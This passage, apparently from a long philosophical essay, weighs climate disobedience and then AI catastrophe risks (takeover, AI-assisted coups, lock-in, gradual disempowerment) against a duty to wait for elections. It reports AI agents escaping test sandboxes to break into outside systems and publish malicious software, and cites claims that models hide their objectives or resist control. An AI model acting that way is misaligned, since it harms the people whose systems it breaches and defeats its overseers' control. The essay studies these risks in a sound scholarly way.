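Extinction Rebellion's own proposal would have avoided this weakness by making the government follow the assembly. But about a hundred unelected people would then have decided matters for the whole country, and nobody could have removed them. That fails Popper's requirement that citizens be able to dismiss their rulers.

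The blockades do not seem to have won people over to a citizens' assembly either. Kenward and Brick analysed surveys of the same people before, during and after the April protests and found no overall change in how many thought an assembly would handle climate change better than governments had, although opinions on this became somewhat more polarised during the protests.

### Just Stop Oil

Just Stop Oil appeared in early 2022 with a narrower demand, that the government stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. Its actions needed few people. In October 2022 its members threw soup at Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*, which was behind glass, and in November some climbed gantries over the M25, London's orbital motorway, forcing the police to stop traffic. The following summer they interrupted Wimbledon and other sporting events.

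*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) reports that Just Stop Oil described its method as applying nonviolent pressure until it forced change. Its members wanted a particular policy, not only a debate about it. Their protest could still have had the effect that Markovits describes, because he allows for protesters whose motives go beyond what justifies their protest.

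The facts also fit his idea of a deficit better than they did in 2019. In March 2023 only 106 articles in British newspapers mentioned oil or gas licences, although a poll in May found that more people supported a ban on new licences than opposed one. By that summer the Conservative government was defending new licences and Labour was opposing them, and the public could choose between the parties at the July 2024 general election.

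On Markovits's theory, the justification for disobedience ended at some point in those months. Labour won the election after promising to issue no new licences, but Just Stop Oil kept disrupting public events. By then it wanted the government to agree to end the use of fossil fuels by 2030. Its supporters could answer that the public had not properly debated this larger question. But campaigners can always find another question that the public has neglected, so this reasoning would justify disobedience indefinitely.

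Sentences became much harsher during the campaign. In 2022 Parliament set a maximum sentence of ten years for causing a public nuisance. In July 2024 a judge sentenced five activists to between four and five years in prison for planning the motorway protest. The Court of Appeal shortened all five sentences in March 2025, the longest to four years. West German courts only fined the Mutlangen blockaders, who had delayed far fewer people. Brownlee argues that the law should sometimes excuse nonviolent climate activists because of their deep conviction, and that their willingness to act openly and accept the consequences is evidence of that conviction.

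Later that month Just Stop Oil announced that it would end its disruptive protests, saying that it had achieved its demand. Fifteen of its members were in prison at about that time, according to The Journal (2025). The Labour government had stopped issuing new licences, but Berglund and colleagues conclude that nobody can know whether the parties would have taken different positions without the protests.

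### What disruption does to attention

Research on this kind of protest is easier to follow if we separate its possible effects on public attention to the issue, support for the cause, and policy.

The best evidence is for disruption's effect on attention. In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) examined Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 and argued that even a small, stigmatised group can use disruption to influence what the media and politicians discuss. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 per cent. Protesters' violence also attracted attention but moved the discussion toward law and order.

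To estimate the effect of violence, Wasow compared places where it happened to rain after the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968 with places where it did not, because rain keeps people off the streets. He estimated that the riots moved between 1.5 and 7.9 per cent of white voters toward the Republicans and may have decided that year's election. This assumes that April's rain affected November's votes only through the riots.

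British climate protesters also drew a lot of attention. Kenward and Brick found that the share of people who had heard of Extinction Rebellion rose from 9 to 48 per cent during the April 2019 protests. In other polls, the share who named the environment among the country's three most important issues rose from about 17 to 27 per cent. Just Stop Oil later received far more coverage than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth. In April 2023, Extinction Rebellion held a lawful march hundreds of times larger than any Just Stop Oil protest, but got less coverage that month than Just Stop Oil did.

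However, much of this attention went to the protesters rather than to oil licences. Berglund and colleagues found that only about 14 per cent of the articles on Just Stop Oil mentioned licences. In the news database they used, the most common subject labels for these articles were civil unrest and crime. Over time, journalists quoted the activists less and their critics more. Even the fairly sympathetic *Guardian* stated the group's demand clearly less often, in 19 of 27 articles in April 2022 but only 2 of 34 in June 2023. When the researchers surveyed 250 people in July 2023, 83 per cent had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 people could say roughly what it wanted. The sample was not fully representative.

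This is awkward for the theory of agenda-setting protest, since people can't deliberate about a question they don't know. Some evidence does support the theory. Articles about licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, shortly after a peak in articles about Just Stop Oil. But on 31 July the prime minister had promised to grant many new licences, which would have been news even without the protests. Ministers did use Just Stop Oil to attack Labour's policy, so the protests may have helped make licences a party issue even though few people understood the demand.

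### What it does to support and to policy

People generally dislike disruptive protesters. Only 16 per cent of the public had a favourable view of Just Stop Oil in 2023. It is less clear whether disruption also turns people against the cause.

Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, had YouGov survey people before and after Just Stop Oil's M25 protests of November 2022, and 1,415 people answered both times. Markus Ostarek and colleagues published the results in a journal in 2024. The researchers were looking for a "radical flank effect", in which a radical group makes moderate groups seem more acceptable. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become warmer toward Friends of the Earth.

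Their support for climate policies did not increase in the same way, and if anything the link was slightly negative. The study also has a weakness that is hard to avoid outside a laboratory. A United Nations climate conference took place during the same fortnight, so people who began following climate news more closely might have heard more about both groups without either group affecting the other.

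Experiments avoid this problem because researchers decide at random who reads about what. Their results conflict:

- In *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, researchers showed 8,001 French people one of four protests, from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure, or no protest. The extreme protests reduced support for the activists and for climate policies, and the more extreme the protest, the larger the fall. Moderate groups gained nothing.
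- Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, one of 178 Australian students and one of 511 people in Britain, who read about either a rally or a blockade with spray paint. The extreme protests could turn people against the activists, but the researchers found no loss of support for climate action.
- Vandeweerdt, in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, reports preliminary results from Britain with 100 real news articles. The 2,573 readers were more likely than 649 non-readers to name the environment as a top problem and slightly more likely to support climate policies, but fewer of them called themselves environmentalists.

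The results may conflict partly because the participants read different things. The French participants saw protests chosen to differ in severity, whereas the British participants saw a random selection of real coverage, most of it about Just Stop Oil. An article about a climate protest also reminds people of climate change, which may explain some of the gain. Defenders of agenda-setting protest would not object to this, since they want people reminded. None of these experiments can show the effect of reading such articles for three years.

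Polls on licences give a rough picture of longer-term opinion. By July 2023 more people opposed a ban on new licences than supported one, but by February 2025 supporters were ahead again, by about as much as before the argument began. Berglund and colleagues think the government's arguments about energy security probably caused the temporary change. They note that it happened mainly among Conservative voters and that hardly anyone knew what Just Stop Oil wanted. If they are right, the public did reconsider for a while, but mostly by following party leaders, which is not quite what Smith and Markovits meant by deliberation.

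The evidence on policy is the weakest. *The Impacts of Climate Activism*, a 2025 review of 50 studies by Laura Thomas-Walters and colleagues, found strong evidence that activism moves public opinion and media coverage in favour of climate action, though this varies with tactics and place. It found only suggestive evidence that activism affects emissions or environmental policy. Protest may work mainly when the public already agrees. Climate Emergency Fund's *Literature Review* (2026) cites American research in which protest and favourable opinion together influenced legislators more than either could alone. The fund gives money to disruptive groups, including Just Stop Oil, so it has an interest in concluding that protest works.

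The law on protest did change. Conservative ministers cited Just Stop Oil when they gave the police more powers, which also apply to campaigners for other causes. In the 2023 survey by Berglund and colleagues, only 29 per cent of people wanted prison sentences for nonviolent disruption such as blocking a road. But when pollsters asked in 2024 about the actual sentences of Just Stop Oil's members, most people approved. In Wasow's account, harsh treatment of nonviolent protesters helped the American civil rights movement, but it does not seem to have won Just Stop Oil the same sympathy. Harsh penalties may also fail to deter activists. The Guardian's *Criminalisation of climate protesters in UK is counterproductive, research finds* (2026) describes a study of 1,300 campaigners which found that penalties made them more determined to disrupt.

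### People who cannot vote yet

Climate campaigners often say they act for children and people not yet born, who have no vote. They can answer the objection about equal say by pointing out that a vote gives equal weight only to the judgement of those who can vote, which excludes the people who will live longest with the result.

This argument depends on irreversibility. Every law affects people who are too young to vote on it, but they can usually repeal it when they grow up. Much of the carbon dioxide emitted, however, stays in the air for centuries and is very expensive to remove. A majority that decides to emit more therefore makes a choice whose effects later voters will have little power to change.

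The argument is more convincing about the majority's authority than about the protesters'. Future people did not appoint Extinction Rebellion, and a supporter of new oil fields can also claim to speak for them, by arguing that they will be grateful for a richer economy. The children who went on strike from school had a stronger claim than most of the adults protesting at road junctions, because they had no vote and were speaking for themselves. There are also lawful ways to represent future people. Since 2016, for example, Wales has had a commissioner who advises public bodies on the interests of future generations.

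A campaigner can avoid most of these difficulties by asking voters to consider future people instead of claiming to speak for future people. But this approach supports only protest that gets voters to reconsider a question. It doesn't support blocking a refinery until it closes, because someone who does that has decided for future people what they would want.

García Gibson (2021), in *Undemocratic Climate Protests*, thinks campaigners should admit this more openly. Several philosophers have defended coercive climate protests as democratic, in the way Markovits does. García Gibson replies that such protests do not always improve deliberation and give protesters a kind of control over official decisions that other affected people lack. For example, a farmer in Bangladesh may suffer more from British emissions than anyone in London, but cannot join a protest that blocks the M25.

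He argues that these protests can still be justified, because climate change endangers hundreds of millions of lives, and this outweighs people's right to democracy when infringing it is necessary to limit the danger. He accepts that democracy loses something, which is more candid than calling every blockade democratic. But given how weak the evidence on policy is, it would be hard to show that any particular blockade was necessary for reducing emissions.

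### Using up freedom in advance

In Germany, young people made a similar argument in court and won. In March 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on complaints against the country's 2019 climate law, which required emissions to fall by 55 per cent from their 1990 level by 2030 but included few rules for the years after that. One of the complainants was Luisa Neubauer, a leader of the German school strikes.

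The judges reasoned that Germany could emit only a limited amount more carbon dioxide, because the constitution obliges the state to protect the climate and German law had adopted the goal of keeping warming well below 2°C. The government's environmental advisers had put the limit at 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020, and the emissions that the law allowed up to 2030 would use up most of that. Almost everything people do still causes some emissions, directly or indirectly, so after 2030 the state might have to restrict their lives drastically to stay within the limit. The court held that a law permitting generous emissions now can therefore infringe people's freedom in advance.

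The court ordered parliament to set out how emissions would fall after 2030, to spread the burden more fairly over time. It did not find that the 55 per cent target was too low, or that the state had failed in its duty to protect the complainants' lives and health. That summer, parliament went further than the court required, raising the 2030 target to 65 per cent and moving the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

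The court accepted that a decision can be objectionable because it takes away later choices, even though a new majority could repeal it. The ruling also covers gradual losses of choice. Climate change does not strictly foreclose choice, since German voters in 2035 will still be able to vote, but they may have far fewer acceptable options. The judges noted that elections encourage politicians to think short-term and that future generations have no voice in them. However, the successful complaints came from living people who could expect to suffer the restrictions themselves.

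The complainants also avoided much of the objection about equal say. Independent judges heard both sides and applied a constitution that binds every party. Their ruling made parliament reconsider but left most of the answer to parliament, which is what Markovits thinks disobedience may do. But this route is open only where judges can overrule a legislature. British judges can't strike down an Act of Parliament, although in 2022 and 2024 the High Court found the government's plans for meeting its own climate targets unlawful.

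A legislature can also weaken a law after a court victory. In 2024 the German parliament ended the law's binding yearly targets for individual sectors such as transport, which had missed its targets. Less than a year after the ruling, the group Last Generation had begun to block German roads. Its members could hardly say that the courts had ignored the problem, so they had to argue that the government was not doing what the law now required. They later demanded a citizens' assembly too.

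## Advanced AI: which outcomes would end later choice

Climate change narrows later choices without ending them. Some feared AI outcomes would end elections or make them pointless, while others would do permanent harm but leave elections intact. People often call both kinds "catastrophic risks", but only outcomes that end later choice support the narrower reply to the duty to wait.

### Extinction and loss of control

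In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) analyse the fear of extinction as an argument with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. They support the second premise by arguing that AI systems may acquire goals that conflict with ours, compete with people for scarce resources and resist attempts to control them. Millions of systems with roughly human abilities might be enough to destroy humanity if they ran much of the economy and many weapons, so they don't think the threat requires superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything.

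The three philosophers distinguish four outcomes and count only the first three as failures to survive. The first is extinction, the end of human life. The second is near-extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years. The third is a loss of autonomy, in which AI systems become so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices. The fourth is a loss of control, in which AI systems hold political power but may leave people free in their private lives.

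A loss of control matters more to the duty to wait than near-extinction does. The survivors of a near-extinction could in principle hold elections again, but people living comfortably under AI rulers would have lost the power to dismiss their government, which Popper thought was the point of democracy. The philosopher Vredenburgh would add to these outcomes a world in which people survive with very low wellbeing. That would be terrible, but it would end later choice only if people also lost the power to improve their lives.

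Extinction is strictly irreversible, and rule by AI would probably be irreversible in practice. Paul Christiano helped invent a standard method of training AI models from human feedback, and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026. In a lecture quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots". Even an American president who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks a takeover might kill many people, but would end human self-determination even if nobody died.

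Christiano expects that if a government tried to regain control of AI systems, they could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Ordinary people might be unable to tell whether an AI system, a company or the government was causing the trouble. Even if elections continued, voters would then struggle to correct the problem because they could not agree on what had caused it.

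### Seizure of power with AI help

People could also use AI to take power for themselves. Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, point out that even dictators need soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, and that these people can refuse. AI systems that surpassed human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking could replace many of these soldiers and officials. A head of state, a military officer or the leader of an AI company might then stage a coup with very few supporters, even in an established democracy. Davidson and colleagues worry about AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties that inspectors miss, and a small group having exclusive access to the most capable systems.

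Citizens have often reversed ordinary coups, sometimes because the army changed sides. A coup becomes practically irreversible to the extent that the new rulers no longer need anyone's cooperation. Such a coup would end choice on every matter for the citizens of one country, but people elsewhere could still govern themselves and might help restore democracy.

The fear of a coup and the fear of an AI takeover can support opposite policies. A government that shut down every private laboratory and kept one secret project might make an accidental takeover less likely, but it would give a few officials the exclusive access to advanced AI that Davidson and colleagues fear.

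### Lock-in

Whether a coup ends later choice depends on how long the new regime lasts. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, list what has ended regimes in the past, including foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, and changes in technology or society that favoured new values. They argue that an institution could escape all of these with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do the mental work that people do. The institution could store an exact record of its founders' values and use AI systems to interpret and carry them out, so that successors would not reinterpret them. The same systems could detect and defeat rebels or invaders. Such an institution might last for millions of years. They describe what would be technically possible and treat its likelihood as a separate question.

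Holden Karnofsky takes lock-in seriously but also has doubts about it. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on his blog Cold Takes, he calls it one of the weakest parts of his case for the importance of this century and admits that his main discussion of it was "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and colleagues offer a much fuller argument, but nobody can test a prediction about millions of years.

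The objection to a duty to wait for the next election holds even if a regime would last a century rather than millions of years. Such a regime would outlive nearly everyone who opposed it, so telling them to wait would be absurd. It is also much easier to imagine one-party rule lasting a century than a billion years.

A majority might also vote to lock in its present values by having AI systems enforce them permanently, because it sincerely believes they are right. That would be practically irreversible and would end later choice on whatever issues those values covered, which might be one or nearly all.

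### Gradual loss of influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without a coup or a rebellion by machines. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI does most of the work, a government has less reason to listen to its citizens, and a company that keeps people in charge may lose business to a faster rival.

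Kulveit and colleagues cite several earlier versions of this idea. In 2019 Christiano thought a sudden loss of control unlikely and warned of a "slow-rolling catastrophe", in which people use AI to pursue whatever they can measure. In 2023 Critch and Russell described companies that automate to work faster and then prefer to trade with other automated companies, until industry can run without people.

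Each step in this process can be reversed. A ministry that replaces its officials with AI can hire people again next year. But going back gets harder as people lose skills and other institutions come to rely on the same systems, so the whole process may become practically irreversible without anyone noticing when. It would eventually affect choice on every matter, and citizens might go on voting while their votes made less and less difference.

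The critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that these scenarios all assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. That assumption is open to doubt, because a society whose institutions are failing may also fail to build power stations and data centres.

Gradual loss only weakly supports step 3 of the reply, the claim that the outcome may arrive before elections, legislation and courts act. If the loss takes 30 years, opponents will have several elections in which to make their case. They can argue that each election will matter less than the one before, which is a good reason to start campaigning early but a weaker reason to break the law now.

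### Public release of model weights

Publishing a model's weights is the easiest of the disputed outcomes to bring about. It is also the clearest case of strict irreversibility, because no later law can ensure that every copy is deleted.

By itself, though, a release ends only the choice of whether people can have that model. Voters can still punish misuse, improve their defences and forbid the next release. An opponent of a release is therefore in a similar position to an opponent of genetically modified oilseed rape, unless the model is capable enough to help someone bring about one of the other outcomes.

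Theft has the same effect as publication. In an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano worried that companies might build a very powerful system, delay its use for safety reasons, and then lose it to thieves. The companies could then no longer slow down, even if they saw something going wrong. But open release makes it harder for one group to keep the best systems for itself, which reduces the risk of a coup.

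### The break-ins of 2026

The most direct evidence about loss of control comes from AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from their closed environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI did not find out for days, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, a lawsuit by four American campaign groups.

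Two days after OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic began to search the records of its own tests. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) describes the three incidents that Anthropic reported on 30 July. One Claude model entered a company's working database, another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets.

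Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records and missed a fourth incident, which happened in January. After finding it in August, the company searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). All four incidents happened during hacking tests that an outside partner had built. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake. They had also left out the safeguards Anthropic puts on released models.

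The test setting explains much, but not all, of this behaviour, since the testers had asked for hacking and the models did it in the wrong place. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. Britain's AI Security Institute had also reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet in a test where the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

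The lawsuit also cites news reports that OpenAI's agents tried to break into a university library in New Mexico and entered an Australian government health database. It cites other reports that Anthropic's models sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got around a paywall protecting vote data in Georgia.

These incidents show that capable agents sometimes break into systems without anyone intending it, and that their makers may take days or months to notice. They do not show that any agent sought power for itself. The damage was limited and took away no one's power to decide. The incidents are therefore good evidence that companies have imperfect control of their agents, but weak evidence about how likely a permanent loss of control is.

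### Warnings from inside the companies

People close to the work estimate the danger to be much higher than the incidents alone would justify. Christiano told his Toronto audience in November 2026 that if development continued as fast as possible, a takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip". He told Patel that the risk for the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano had written of possible "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" when he joined OpenAI's board, and that he did not think the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms immediately.

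In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that the leading companies were "gambling with our lives" (Semafor, *How do you price the end of the world?*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade above 10 per cent, and The State of AI quotes him as saying that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

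Anthropic told potential investors in October that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company wrote in its share filing that its models now do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and have become better at hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline". It added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. Anthropic also accepted, in a passage quoted in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026), that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

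A risk statement is weak evidence that a danger is likely, because companies list remote dangers partly to protect themselves if investors later sue. But a company selling shares also has reason to seem safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played the danger down. The filing does show that the company, and not only its opponents, acknowledges that catastrophe is possible.

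The estimates are also for different outcomes. Hubinger meant human extinction, and Christiano meant a takeover that some or all people might survive. Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent, but the lawsuit quotes him as giving a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include disasters that democracy would survive. Of these, Christiano's figures are the most relevant to the duty to wait, because a takeover would end later choice whether or not people survived it.

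### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject this view. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly, but over decades. They distinguish inventing a method from building products with it and from people adopting those products. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Organisations will probably be even slower to trust AI with dangerous tasks, because regulators, insurers and customers will want evidence first.

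On this view, people keep control through many ordinary safeguards, such as access limits, monitoring and human approval, without relying on perfect alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend improving society's resilience, meaning its ability to absorb and recover from harm. They distrust drastic early measures. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands, for example, would concentrate power and create single points of failure, so it could increase the danger it was meant to prevent.

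If they are right, step 3 of the reply fails, because slow adoption would give voters time to see the harm and respond, as they eventually did with leaded petrol. Their view is mainly about how quickly society puts AI's abilities to use, so rapid progress in those abilities does not refute it.

But Christiano fears a system trained in a data centre that becomes uncontrollable before the public adopts it. Caution by hospitals and banks would not affect this. In his scenario, adoption matters only within the AI company itself, where it has been fast, as Anthropic's account of its own research suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded part of the point. In a November 2025 essay with the forecasters who wrote *AI 2027*, they agreed that very strong general AI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. The two sides still disagree about whether it will arrive soon.

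### Would a smaller accident come first?

Democracies often learn from accidents. Germany decided to close its reactors sooner after Fukushima, and voters might likewise act after a frightening but survivable AI accident, before anything worse happened. The losing side would then still have a strong duty to wait, since waiting would bring the evidence it lacks.

*AI Survival Stories* started a debate about this in the journal *Philosophy of AI*. Cappelen and colleagues think accidents offer one of the likelier routes to a ban on dangerous AI research. They even see a downside to safety work, because preventing an accident may also prevent a ban. Suppose that in 2030 a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city. Nobody is alarmed, research continues, and in 2040 a stronger AI defeats the safety system and destroys humanity. Losing the city might have led to a ban. They therefore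 want campaigners to prepare to use accidents politically.

An accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if an AI system clearly caused it, and if engineers can't prevent another with a small change. Large accidents are rarer than small ones, however, and people tolerate some harms almost indefinitely, such as air pollution, which kills about seven million people a year, and cars, which kill more than a million.

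Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that this strategy is either ethical or effective. They question whether anyone may make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come or may prove unnecessary. If an AI system kills a few people, companies can call the deaths a technical fault, and after a much larger accident it may be too late to act. There may also be no warning, because a system with dangerous goals could behave well until it was strong enough to win. They would rather build a movement around job losses, which are harder to dismiss as a fault.

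In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues say they never proposed to cause accidents or to allow them in any morally important sense, only to be ready when one happens. They doubt that unemployment would produce a lasting ban. The Luddites failed to stop textile machinery, though an old New Jersey law, inspired partly by fear of automation, still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. Angry workers in the United States also have little influence on policy in China.

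Vredenburgh thinks accidents are least useful as warnings when a danger builds slowly. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks reduced their cash reserves for years. They could borrow from one another when they ran short, so individual failures caused little alarm until the whole system was fragile. The same could happen if people gradually lose influence to AI and everything seems to work until it is too late to go back. Vredenburgh recommends testing the system for weaknesses, as central banks now do, instead of waiting for it to fail.

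The 2026 break-ins meet only one of the conditions for an accident that leads to a ban. AI agents clearly caused them, but the harm was small, and companies could promise to correct the test settings. The makers of leaded petrol similarly blamed careless workers for the deaths at their plants in 1925. Anthropic was more candid and also admitted faults in its models.

Much of the response was about security. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records, and Anthropic changed its practices and arranged an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI paused some of its training for short periods. In November the four campaign groups asked a court in San Francisco for an order against five companies, including Google and Meta. None of this is a ban, but companies and campaigners learned something and acted on it within months.

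Both sides can cite this record. Defenders of waiting can argue that the incidents were survivable and have started a lawful response. Christiano, however, said that the field had recently seen "roughly the things we might expect to see shortly before something really bad". If he is right, the small accidents have already happened, and it is still uncertain whether institutions can respond before a large one.

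### The costs of delay

Supporters of AI can argue that a pause would itself cause irreversible harm, such as the deaths of patients whom AI medicine might have saved. A country that pauses may also lose its lead to a worse government, which could then use AI to dominate others. Cappelen and colleagues add that advanced AI might reduce other threats to human survival.

The usual reply is that people can lift a pause but cannot undo extinction. This reply is fairly strong when the harm from a pause is delayed medical progress. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose a one-year delay stops AI from preventing 1 per cent of one year's deaths, or 600,000. With about eight billion people alive, the delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about one in 13,000. The deaths would be terrible, but the survivors could still end the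 pause.

But the delay reduces the risk only if someone uses the extra time to make AI safer. Otherwise the patients die and the risk stays the same, which is a serious problem for a protest that stops work without a plan for what should happen next.

The reply also assumes that lifting a pause puts people back where they were, which may not be true. Sterri and Skjelbred argue that if a government bans the use of AI but not research, investors will keep developing stronger systems while they wait for the ban to end. Society would then meet these systems all at once, with little experience of weaker ones. A ban on research would avoid most of this problem but would be harder to enforce. Some proposals also go well beyond a pause. Cappelen and colleagues are looking for a ban that would hold for thousands of years, which its supporters can hardly defend as easy to lift.

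The irreversibility argument for a pause is weakest when the fear is that a worse government would take the lead. If a rival overtook a democracy during a pause and used AI to make its own rule permanent, ending the pause would not restore the democracy's lead. Pausing and continuing would then both risk ending later choice, so irreversibility alone would not be a reason to prefer either. Cappelen and colleagues accept that countries without a ban could expect much faster economic growth, which would tempt other countries to abandon their bans.

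Christiano disputes the assumption that going faster protects a lead. He told Patel that the companies' security is too weak to prevent China from stealing their best systems, so a race may produce those systems for everyone. He wants companies to pause work on algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. This answers the objection better than a general appeal to caution because he specifies the pause's purpose and when it should end. But the strength of his answer depends on how close the rival is and how much progress it would make without theft.

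The symmetry is therefore incomplete. Opponents of a short pause with a clear purpose can still end it by winning the next vote, so they keep a strong duty to wait if they lose the first. Supporters of a long worldwide ban have to show more, because it would need strict enforcement and its opponents might never get another real chance to reverse it.

### How probable must foreclosure be?

Cappelen and colleagues estimate the chance that AI destroys humanity by imagining four layers of protection. Progress might stall for scientific reasons, humanity might ban dangerous research, AI systems might have harmless goals, or people might detect and disable the harmful ones. Destruction requires all four to fail, so the chance of destruction is the product of the four chances of failure:

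- If each layer has a 90 per cent chance of working, destruction has a chance of 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000.
- At 50 per cent each, the chance is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent.
- At 10 per cent each, it is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent.

The pessimist's result is 6,561 times the optimist's, although their estimates for each layer differ by a factor of only nine. Cappelen and colleagues think the optimist is overconfident and that the true figure is at least 5 per cent.

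Svarc (2025) argues in *Defending Alignment* that they never show that powerful AI systems would come into destructive conflict with people. The philosopher Leonard Dung points out that humanity might survive in some way they have not listed, so their method gives an upper limit on the chance that humanity does not survive. They accept Dung's point in principle but doubt that they have missed much.

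Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, thinks someone with no idea how reliable the layers are should estimate a higher chance that they all fail than simple multiplication suggests. As an extreme example, suppose all four layers have the same chance of failing, and every value from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. Each layer's average chance of failing is 50 per cent, so simple multiplication gives a one in sixteen chance that all four fail. The actual average is one in five, because when one layer is unreliable the others are too. Grossi also distinguishes risk from uncertainty, and thinks uncertainty affects any estimate of this kind.

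These figures cover a few thousand years, but the duty to wait concerns the next few years. If a 5 per cent risk were spread evenly over 2,000 years, the chance of disaster in one four-year parliament would be about one in 10,000. A risk of 10 per cent a year would mean a 34 per cent chance within four years (1 − 0.9⁴). Protesters therefore need evidence that much of the danger will come soon, not just that the total risk is large.

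The chance required also depends on which reading of the reply they adopt. If the decision loses authority because the losers may get no later turn, a 10 per cent chance of foreclosure weakens that authority only a little, since the losers will probably still get their turn. The chance would have to be large, perhaps as high as Christiano's coin flip, before the duty weakened much. If the danger outweighs the duty, even a 1 per cent chance is an enormous danger, but protesters must show that their own act would reduce it. If disobedience protects democracy itself, Rijpkema's rule of thumb for banning parties suggests comparing the danger with the damage the act does to democracy. A brief sit-in does very little damage, so a fairly small chance might be enough.

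Vredenburgh identifies a further difficulty in applying any threshold. A model slightly stronger than the last may add too little risk to cross the threshold, and the same is true of each model after it, though together they may be very dangerous. A company can defend each step by considering it alone, while a protester can condemn the same step by counting the whole series. Both can calculate the risk correctly and still disagree, and the precautionary principle, under which decision-makers should avoid a serious enough chance of grave harm, does not specify how many decisions to count together.

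Protesters can partly answer the objection about equal say by citing risk estimates from people who build AI, such as Amodei or Hubinger, because they are then not simply preferring their own judgement to their neighbours'. But people who build AI chose their careers partly because they expected it to become extremely powerful, so they are not a fair sample of informed opinion. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can estimate such risks reliably enough to base policy on the numbers.

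When informed people disagree this widely, the public has good reason to examine the question. That supports agenda-setting protest even if the probability is fairly low, but preventive direct action is justified only if one of the higher estimates is correct. Christiano, whose estimates are among the highest, has so far tried to change the industry through lectures, interviews and a seat on OpenAI's board. Few citizens have access to a company's board, but they can vote, campaign and support lawsuits like the one in San Francisco.

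## The EU AI Act and the pacing problem

Votes, campaigns and lawsuits can prevent an AI catastrophe only if they change the law in time. People disagree about how soon a catastrophe might happen, but it is easier to check how fast lawmakers respond to AI. The European Union's AI Act provides more than five years of evidence.

### How law falls behind

The American legal scholar Gary Marchant and his colleagues argued in 2011 that the pacing problem, the lag of law behind technology, was growing because technologies were developing faster while legislatures, agencies and courts were slowing down. Larry Downes, who writes about technology and business, proposed a general law that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally.

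Sometimes lawmaking itself is slow. In 1958 the US Congress banned any food additive that causes cancer in animals. Scientists soon found that about half of all chemicals do so at very high doses, but Congress did not revise the rule until 1996. Even when a good law exists, enforcement can be slow. In 2001 an American appeals court judged what Microsoft had done to its competitors six years earlier, and remarked that six years seemed "an eternity" in the computer industry. Finally, a rule may be outdated when it takes effect, or soon afterwards, because its drafters had an earlier technology in mind.

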